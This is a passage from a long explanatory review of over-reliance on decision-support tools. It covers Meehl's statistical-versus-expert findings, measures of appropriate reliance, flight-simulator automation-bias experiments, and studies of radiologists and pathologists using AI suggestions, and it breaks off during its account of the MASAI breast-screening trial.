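# Over-reliance on AI decision support, and whether more advanced tools help people decide better

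## What over-reliance is, and how to tell whether a tool helps

A decision-support tool is software that informs or advises a person who still makes the decision. Examples include a risk score given to a judge, an automated warning in a cockpit, a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, and a chatbot that a doctor consults about a diagnosis. The term excludes software that acts without a person making the decision.

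These tools differ a great deal in what they give the user. A simple tool answers one fixed question with a score, a label, an alert or a single recommendation. Even a neural network with millions of parameters is a simple tool if the user sees only the phrase "high risk". An advanced tool can take in context, discuss a case, and generate or compare options. Today, most advanced tools run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The border is a bit blurry, because a language model can also run a simple tool, such as a hospital screen that shows doctors only one label.

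Over-reliance means following a tool's advice more than its accuracy and the person's own information justify. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the advice more than its accuracy justifies. Both terms describe what people do, so *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance from trust. People also rely on tools to save time or avoid risk, so a clerk with a long queue may follow a program they distrust.

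Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice and to discount information that contradicts it. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Mosier and her co-workers, who studied pilots using flight management systems and saw them treat the advice as a mental shortcut instead of looking for other information. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong advice, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's bad correction. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks a misspelling that has no red line under it.

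### When following the tool is the right thing to do

This vocabulary might suggest that a careful person resists advice. For a large class of questions, seventy years of research point the other way.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about how best to predict what people will do. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates its question as whether an expert or a rule predicts better when both are given the same data. The problem has a small set of possible outcomes, the collection of data is fixed, and the rule counts what happened in similar past cases. Meehl answered that the rule would never do worse than the expert.

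The earliest study he found dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared his scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the two psychiatrists, and 86% for the scores. Predictions that a man would break it were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists, and 51% for the scores. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method gave a prediction for every man.

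This modest advantage for a very crude formula turned out to be typical. Recht reports two later reviews that pooled such comparisons. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 predictions. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 46% of them and the expert in under 6%, while the two were within about five percentage points of each other in 48%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured statistics and 10% the expert.

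*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), gives examples of formulas that predicted better than experts even though nobody had optimised their weights. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that the faculty later gave the same students (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college correlated at 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but other comparisons in the article also favour the formula. In another study, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the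 time.

Dawes's explanation was that people are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining that information. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a statistical model that used the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

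Recht adds another reason why statistical rules beat experts, which is that Meehl scored both by their average over many cases. If the future resembles the past and only the average counts, the best possible method is to group cases that look alike in the data and give each group the answer that scored best before, which is what a statistical rule does. An expert can only win by knowing something that is missing from the data. Meehl's own example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who sees the plaster cast will predict better than the rule that week. Meehl accepted this, but replied that if experts were good at spotting such exceptions, their averages should show it, and mostly they hadn't.

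The result covers only questions with a short list of answers and data that a machine can read. Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and a simple tool is little help with those. Where the result applies, it is usually sensible for a person to follow a good formula over their own hunch.

### Scoring the person and the tool together

Expert against formula is also not the situation that most users face. They have the formula's output in front of them and still decide. How well that arrangement works depends on three quantities:

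team accuracy = a·r1 + (1 − a)·r0

Here a is the tool's accuracy, r1 is the chance that the final decision is correct when the advice is right, and r0 is the chance that it is correct when the advice is wrong. Over-reliance lowers r0, and under-reliance lowers r1.

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and gets 70% right alone. If they ignored the tool, r1 and r0 would both be 0.70, assuming the tool's mistakes don't cluster on the questions that people find hard. Listening to the tool raises r1 and lowers r0, so whether it helps depends on how much r1 rises for each point that r0 falls. The numbers below are invented.

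| Tool alone (a) | r1 | r0 | Person with tool | Compared with each alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 82% | beats both |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 78% | beats the person, loses to the tool |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.05 | about 93% | beats the person, loses to the tool |

Researchers call it augmentation when the person with the tool does better than the person alone, which happens in every row. They call it synergy when the person with the tool does better than both the person alone and the tool alone, which happens only for the 82% team.

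The team beats the tool when the mistakes the person catches outnumber the good recommendations they reject, which happens when (1 − a)·r0 is larger than a·(1 − r1). Per 100 decisions, the person in the 82% team catches 6 mistakes and rejects 4 good recommendations, so the team ends 2 points above the tool. With r0 at 0.10, the person catches only 2 mistakes and still rejects 4 good recommendations, so the team ends 2 points below it.

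People using the 95% tool make far better decisions than those in the other rows, but the tool would do better without them. It makes so few mistakes that users have little to catch, and whenever they wrongly doubt it, they lose a correct answer. To break even at r1 = 0.98, they would have to catch 38% of the tool's mistakes. So as tools improve, augmentation gets easier to achieve but synergy gets harder, and a report that "the tool helped" could refer to either.

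### Accepting wrong advice is not yet over-reliance

Many experiments count it as over-reliance whenever a person accepts wrong advice from the tool, but this measure can mislead. The team with the 95% tool loses 4.75 points by accepting wrong advice and 1.9 points by rejecting right advice, so by this measure its main problem is over-reliance. But a user who accepted every recommendation would score 95%, compared with the team's 93.35%, which suggests that the team should rely on the tool more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points to the same contradiction in published experiments.

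Their repair starts from the cases where the tool's advice differs from the person's own first judgement, because agreement reveals nothing about who followed whom. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person ends up with the tool's answer:

γ = Pr(final decision = tool's advice | tool's advice ≠ person's own judgement)

The appropriate reliance level is that of a rational user who sees the same case, advice and first judgement as the real person, knows how often the advice and the judgement are each right in cases like this one, and follows whichever is more likely to be right. A real person over-relies if their γ is higher than that user's, and under-relies if it is lower.

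If the person who is right 70% of the time and the tool that is right 95% of the time make independent mistakes, they disagree on 320 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The tool is right in 285 of these and the person in 35. If the person can't tell the 35 cases from the 285, it is rational to side with the tool in all 320. This means giving up a correct answer 35 times, but it isn't over-reliance. If the person can see something that separates the two groups, such as a broken leg, then following the tool every time is over-reliance, because the person had information that justified overruling it.

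Someone can also over-rely on advice that turns out to be right. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe over-reliance as a form of base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by the evidence at hand while forgetting how common the thing is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool flags 90% of fraudulent insurance claims and 10% of honest ones, and that one claim in twenty is fraudulent. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 45 fraudulent ones and 95 honest ones, so a flagged claim is fraudulent about 32% of the time. An adjuster who hears "catches 90%" and treats each flag as 90% certain is over-relying on the tool, even for the 45 flagged claims that are fraudulent.

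Guo and colleagues also split the gap between people's performance and a rational user's into two parts: reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, even if about as often as one should. They re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from a tool about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely. People did follow the tool somewhat too often, but this accounted for very little of the loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. They needed some way to see when the tool was likely to fail, and telling them to be more sceptical would probably not have helped much.

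They also re-analyzed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. The tool was so much better at this than people that even the rational user gained almost nothing from consulting the human opinion. Synergy was therefore practically impossible, so we can infer little from its absence about how well the participants used the tool.

The benchmark is limited because it needs a record of what each person thought before seeing the advice, and because it is an estimate. When every case is different, treating the sample as fully representative overstates how well a rational user could do, so Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious version and report that their conclusions hold. The field has not settled on their definition either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing definitions.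 Ten of the studies follow a convention that counts a case as over-reliance when the person, the tool and the final decision are all wrong, and another ten follow one that leaves such cases out. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or online crowd workers, which is a reason for caution about applying any of this to doctors or judges.

A more basic complaint is that participants often could not have known what a good decision was. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024; it came out in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*) starts with a person who reads a weather forecast and takes an umbrella. Taking it can be the right decision even if it stays dry, because the fair test is whether it was the best choice given the forecast and how bad it would be to get wet. The person can pass that test only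 if someone has told them how bad each outcome would be.

Hullman and colleagues then invent a more realistic study, in which people decide whether to book flights with help from a tool that predicts delays. The participants learn that the tool is 80% accurate and see a figure for its "confidence", but they don't learn how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure measures. When people who also see explanations accept more wrong advice, the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues object that even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answer from the information given.

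Real studies often have the same gap. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of them gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one version of the task. The sample predates the wide use of chatbots, so it doesn't show whether newer work is better. Even without a benchmark, a well-run randomised experiment can establish that people with a tool got more answers right than people without it, but it can't establish that the people who got answers wrong were irrational.

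### What accuracy leaves out

Outside the laboratory, some mistakes are usually worse than others, though the discussion so far has treated them as equally bad. In one version of the flight example, Hullman and colleagues give a traveller +0.5 points for booking a flight that leaves on time, −1 for booking one that is late, −0.5 for passing up a punctual flight and +0.8 for avoiding a late one. Under this scoring, the traveller should avoid any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. A tool that labels a flight with a 40% chance of delay "on time" will be right more often than not, but a traveller who books because of the label will score worse on average than one who avoids the flight.

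Many decisions have no later outcome that shows whether they were right. Mikhaylova and colleagues mention choosing students and allocating welfare, where correctness may stay unknown or emerge only over many similar cases. Ibrahim and colleagues add life choices and ethical judgements, on which people now consult language models. Such decisions can't be scored for accuracy, but one can still ask whether the person weighed what they knew.

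Fairness and responsibility are separate from accuracy. Two equally accurate parole scores can make their mistakes on quite different groups of prisoners. A parole board also owes the prisoner a reason he can dispute, and a total score below ten may not be much of a reason even if it predicts well.

Dawes describes a case in which people separated values from facts. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they expected to be better at stopping an attacker from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side brought ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve. The policymakers named three aims, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury, and sparing bystanders.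 Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each aim, but had no say in how much each aim mattered. The policymakers could not agree on that either, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The bullet with the best total stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and the city council and the other parties accepted it. The experts' ratings could be right or wrong, but the equal weights were a choice about whose safety counted for how much, which could not be settled by measuring accuracy.

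## Warning aids in flight simulators

Psychologists first measured automation bias in aviation. By the 1990s airliners carried computers that calculated routes, monitored the engines and alerted the crew to problems. Investigators had traced many accidents to human error, and the industry expected the new systems to reduce it. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, suspected that the systems would also create new errors. Flight simulators were suited to testing this because experimenters could control when the aid failed.

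### Students with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student sat alone at a computer and flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They gave most of their attention to keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all.

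Half of the students also had a monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and told them what to press. The aid was right on 88 events. On six others it gave no prompt when the student needed to respond, and on another six it gave a direction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The students could therefore check the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen.

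| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | about 6, as there was no false direction to follow |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. The aided students also followed 65% of the false directions. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed all six. This is over-reliance even on the strict definition, because the gauges were in front of the aided students, and every one of them remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate.

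But over the whole session, students with the aid did better than those without it, because they gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was wrong. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal article on this experiment, states in its abstract that participants without the aid out-performed those who had it, which is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

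In the formula for team accuracy, a was 0.88, r1 was about 0.94 and r0 was about 0.47. If r1 and r0 stayed the same, the aid's accuracy would have to fall to about 77% before the students did better without it, though in practice they would probably check a worse aid more often. A student who followed the aid blindly would have scored 88, so the students added almost nothing to it, although they could have scored 100 by checking the gauges and the map. In a real aircraft, one missed engine fire would also outweigh eleven extra gauge resets.

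### Pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake as students playing for course credit, who might simply not have cared. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that they had five indicators of an engine fire besides the alerting system's message. During the flight, the system gave a false fire warning, and virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine.

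In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So although an engine fire is much worse than an unnecessary shutdown, they didn't think this justified shutting down the engine on the message alone.

These flights had no comparison group without the alerting system, so we can't tell from them how much of the behaviour the system caused. Aviation Today mentions a separate study by other researchers in which 25% of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

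In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been present. A pilot may therefore sincerely tell an accident investigator that other instruments confirmed a warning when they did not.

### Why people stop checking

Skitka and Mosier's group proposed several causes, and the student experiment provides some evidence on each.

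The first explanation is that checking takes effort, and a person who expects the aid to catch everything has little reason to keep scanning the gauges. This is plausible, but students with and without the aid rated the task equally difficult and reported trying equally hard. Those with the aid may have saved effort without noticing, which a questionnaire would not detect.

People also tend to obey authorities, and they may treat a computer as one because they think it is cleverer than they are. This was probably not the main reason the students followed the aid, because they underrated it. It was 94% reliable both at announcing events and at giving correct directions, but on average they guessed 81% and 82%. They thought it was wrong almost one time in five, yet they followed it over gauges that they knew were always right. Aviation Today offers a variant of this explanation that fits pilots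 better. When an unexpected warning appears, a pilot may doubt himself and assume that he has missed something, because that seems more likely than a computer fault.

Another possibility is that people feel less responsible when they share a job. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. An automated aid might have the same effect as another member of the group. Students who agreed the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed it made them more accurate, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.66. However, these come from only 39 students who answered after the session, and some may have been explaining their mistakes in hindsight.

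The last proposed cause is that other tasks draw attention away. In the student experiment, the joystick needed constant attention, and students had to look away from the target to check a gauge. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an account centred on attention. They argued that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system because it seems reliable. In both, a person with several tasks shifts attention from whatever the automation seems to be handling to the tasks they must do by hand.

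On this account, the habit grows with experience. Each time the aid is right, not checking it does no harm, so the person checks a little less the next time. Researchers call this learned carelessness. Noticing a failure reverses it, because trust drops sharply and recovers slowly. A very reliable aid rarely fails, so people may monitor it worse than a mediocre one. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible, and that practice does not solve the problem.

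Attention can also explain errors that look like obedience. Later experiments distinguished three ways people come to follow a wrong direction: some never look at the other information, some look at it and discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. A reminder to check would mostly help the people who never look.

Skitka found no significant difference in steering between the aided students and the others, which fits the attentional account poorly. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better. None of the four causes alone explains the errors, and the experiments were not designed to measure how much each contributed.

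### Bainbridge's argument about practice

All of these causes concern what a person does during a single session. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described a problem that develops more slowly. Her argument starts with engineers automating the parts of the work they know how to automate and leaving the rest to the operator, who now has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

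Watching an automated system that rarely goes wrong is exhausting, and people struggle to do it for long. Taking over from it is difficult because it tends to fail in unusual situations that its designers did not foresee. Operators used to stay skilled by doing the ordinary work every day, but the computer now does that work, so they face the hardest cases with less practice. As a result, they need more training than before automation, although one might expect them to need less.

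Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to supervise a computer's decisions. If a plant installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will struggle to judge when it is wrong.

The student flights lasted just over an hour in total, far too short for anyone to lose a skill, so they are not evidence for or against this argument. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) covered later research by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner, which indicated that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. Researchers have since looked for a similar loss in doctors.

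### Accountability, training and a second person

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested whether airline pilots would perform better if they were held accountable for the result, since people may check automation less when they feel less responsible. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. In a later analysis of the data, however, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation had double-checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same association in parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots.

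The association does not prove that feeling accountable made pilots check more. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, and pilots who have just done well may be more willing to claim responsibility. A later experiment with students by Skitka's group did find that people made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots may differ because they already know they are responsible for an aircraft, so an experimenter can add little to their sense of accountability.

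An older safeguard at airlines is to put two people in the cockpit. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six false directions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs did no better than people who flew alone on either kind of error.

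That comparison is slightly unfair to pairs because the co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, though these stood in for the other duties that real co-pilots have. NASA researchers also found automation bias in a companion study of two-person crews of professional pilots, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

The second student experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and the map, and obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six false directions. Another group learned that they must check every direction, and obeyed 3.31. The third group got the same instruction plus an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, and obeyed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. The word "Verify" appeared with every direction for half of the participants,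 but this made no difference.

Even after the best training, people still obeyed 43% of the false directions. None of the training reduced omission errors, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their published article on the experiment. A likely reason is that a false direction gives people an occasion to check, but a silent aid does not. To catch what the aid misses, they have to keep watching the gauges as if they had no aid, which removes much of the reason for having one.

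### From cockpit aids to later AI tools

These aids were very crude by current standards. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025 in which 19,774 people worked with newer systems, and several of the old results reappear. In Kupfer and colleagues' study of hiring, telling people the AI could make errors led them to check its recommendations more, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than noticing a false alarm, much as the students had trouble when the aid gave no warning.

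Unlike the simulator studies, three of the experiments found no general tendency to follow the AI's advice. Romeo and Conti attribute these results mainly to confirmation bias, meaning that people followed advice that agreed with what they already believed. In one of the three, participants were more willing to follow a recommendation to end a teacher's contract when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. The flight simulators could not have revealed this bias, because people have no such prior beliefs about a gauge.

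Romeo and Conti's review can't establish how common automation bias is. They searched for studies that used terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which favours experiments designed to find it. They also left out conference papers and preprints, where much research on AI first appears. The most common measure in their sample was agreement with wrong advice, and Guo and colleagues showed that this measure can count sensible reliance as a fault.

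The simulator percentages do not carry over to other tools either. An aid that fails on 12 events out of 100 in an hour is very different from a warning system that gives one false alarm in a year, or a chatbot whose accuracy varies with the question. The comparison between students with and without the aid, who faced the same events with the same gauges, should carry over better. It shows that an aid can cause people to miss things they would otherwise have noticed.

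The simulators probably made over-reliance look easier to avoid than it usually is, because the students could check the aid's output by glancing at an instrument that was never wrong. Romeo and Conti summarise an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people are more likely to trust a system unduly when its output is hard to verify. A manager who asks a language model whether to open a second shop has no equally reliable way to check the answer. The model can give reasons and answer objections, which no cockpit aid in these experiments could do, so the experiments could not show whether that makes a wrong answer easier to catch or more convincing.

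## Doctors given a single AI suggestion

A radiologist who doubts a program's assessment of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, can usually only look at the same image again. Doctors who read medical images have no equivalent of the flight simulator's gauges to check the program against. The programs in this section are simple tools that give a category, a percentage, a label or a mark on an image.

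### A simulated tool that was often wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings. The category helps doctors choose the next step but isn't a diagnosis. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

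| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so experience helped mainly by making radiologists harder to mislead. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can send a healthy woman for tests she doesn't need. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to have some effect. But in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, he called it surprising that they affected even the very experienced group.

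These percentages don't carry over to hospitals. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) objects that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Team accuracy depends heavily on that error rate. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, the formula for team accuracy gives about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced ones. If the tool were right 95% of the time and the radiologists responded in the same way, the figures would be 77% and 80%.

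They probably wouldn't respond the same way, though, because people tend to check a tool less when it rarely fails. The experiment may therefore overstate the total harm from wrong advice but understate how easily doctors miss a rare mistake.

The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, without testing how the radiologists read without the tool. They missed the correct category about a fifth of the time even when the system suggested it, so they would presumably have got some of the 12 cases wrong anyway. We also cannot apply Guo and colleagues' stricter definition of over-reliance, which requires knowing what each radiologist thought before seeing the suggestion.

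### Working tools and their real mistakes

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did record first judgements and used a working program. Their 28 participants were nearly all pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Doctors need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with the program's estimate on the screen. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

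The program reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants could take their time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had a ten-second countdown. To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one common form of DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the program, the participant switched to the program's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 were from right to wrong.

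The researchers report those 38 cases as a 7% "automation bias rate", which is a share of all assisted assessments, not of the judgements that had been correct. The program brought estimates closer to the truth on average, even though these switches produced more wrong classifications than right ones. Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the program. Nobody repeated the task without it, and a person who estimates 27% one week could easily estimate 23% two weeks later.

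Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but with so few cases this is only weak evidence of a difference. The evidence is better that people relied on the program more when they were rushed. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without.

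Rosbach and colleagues describe this as anchoring bias, which means giving too much weight to a number you have just seen. They also cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to move about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice, which is roughly what their participants did. The participants moved less when the program's estimate was worse than their own, but they still moved towards it. Ideally they would have ignored the worse estimates, but they may have had no way to tell which ones those were. More experienced participants relied on the program less, which protected them from its mistakes but may also have led them to reject good estimates.

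The pathologists were always given a number, but a program that marks suspicious spots can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked, as the flight simulator aid did when it stayed silent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report from July 2026, describes an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancer cases that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%.

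Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at these cases slightly less intensively with the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer but dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

False alarms from the same tool did not mislead the readers in this way. Readers using the tool cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases it wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when they worked alone. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm alone, but only two did with the tool. The tool marked three spots on that mammogram and gave them suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

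False alarms from the AI can mislead people with less experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI.

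### Patients whose recovery contradicted the label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn to distrust a bad tool by seeing what happens to patients. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

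| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "high" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low" patients (0 to 100) | 51 | 47.2 |
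| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from many of the patients labelled "low". On average, they gave it to about ten fewer of these 30 patients than of the 30 labelled "high". At the programmed recovery rates, that means about five fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, they gave a useless drug to more than half of all patients and believed it worked.

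Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians failed to learn from the evidence, which may be a little harsh for the first experiment. A typical physician in that experiment treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones, and recovery rates in groups that small can differ by 20 points by chance. The results could not rule out a modest difference between the groups, so a physician who initially believed the labels had some reason to keep believing them.

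The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because patients recovered just as often without the drug. In both experiments, the ratings for "high" patients were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. Many physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway.

People also make that mistake without AI. They often overestimate useless treatments for illnesses that tend to go away by themselves. Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the patients without labels, and none whose labels came from a human. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount.

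The physicians were also treating a disease they had never heard of, and nobody had told them whether the AI system had been tested. Medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so deferring to the labels at the start was reasonable. But the experiments do show that the wrong labels changed both the treatment and the physicians' opinion of the drug. In the first experiment, how reliable the physicians thought the AI was had no detectable relation to how closely they followed it. Similarly, the students in the flight simulator followed an aid they underrated.

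Hospital doctors rarely get clear feedback on how accurate an AI tool is. Sánchez reports on the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Even a sceptical doctor can't work out these rates by seeing one alert at a time, so someone has to collect the results for many patients.

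### Modern AI in breast screening

Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software, marked suspicious spots on mammograms. According to RSNA, several studies showed that introducing it could impair radiologists' performance. The large trials of modern AI have had much better results.

The most important trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to one of two ways of having their mammograms read. Under the standard method, two radiologists read every examination. Under the other, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, an AI program first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious findings on the images, and the radiologists made the decisions.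 About 90% of the AI-scored examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their reading workload fell by 44%. But a single radiologist using the program might still miss dangerous cancers that a second radiologist would have caught, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one.

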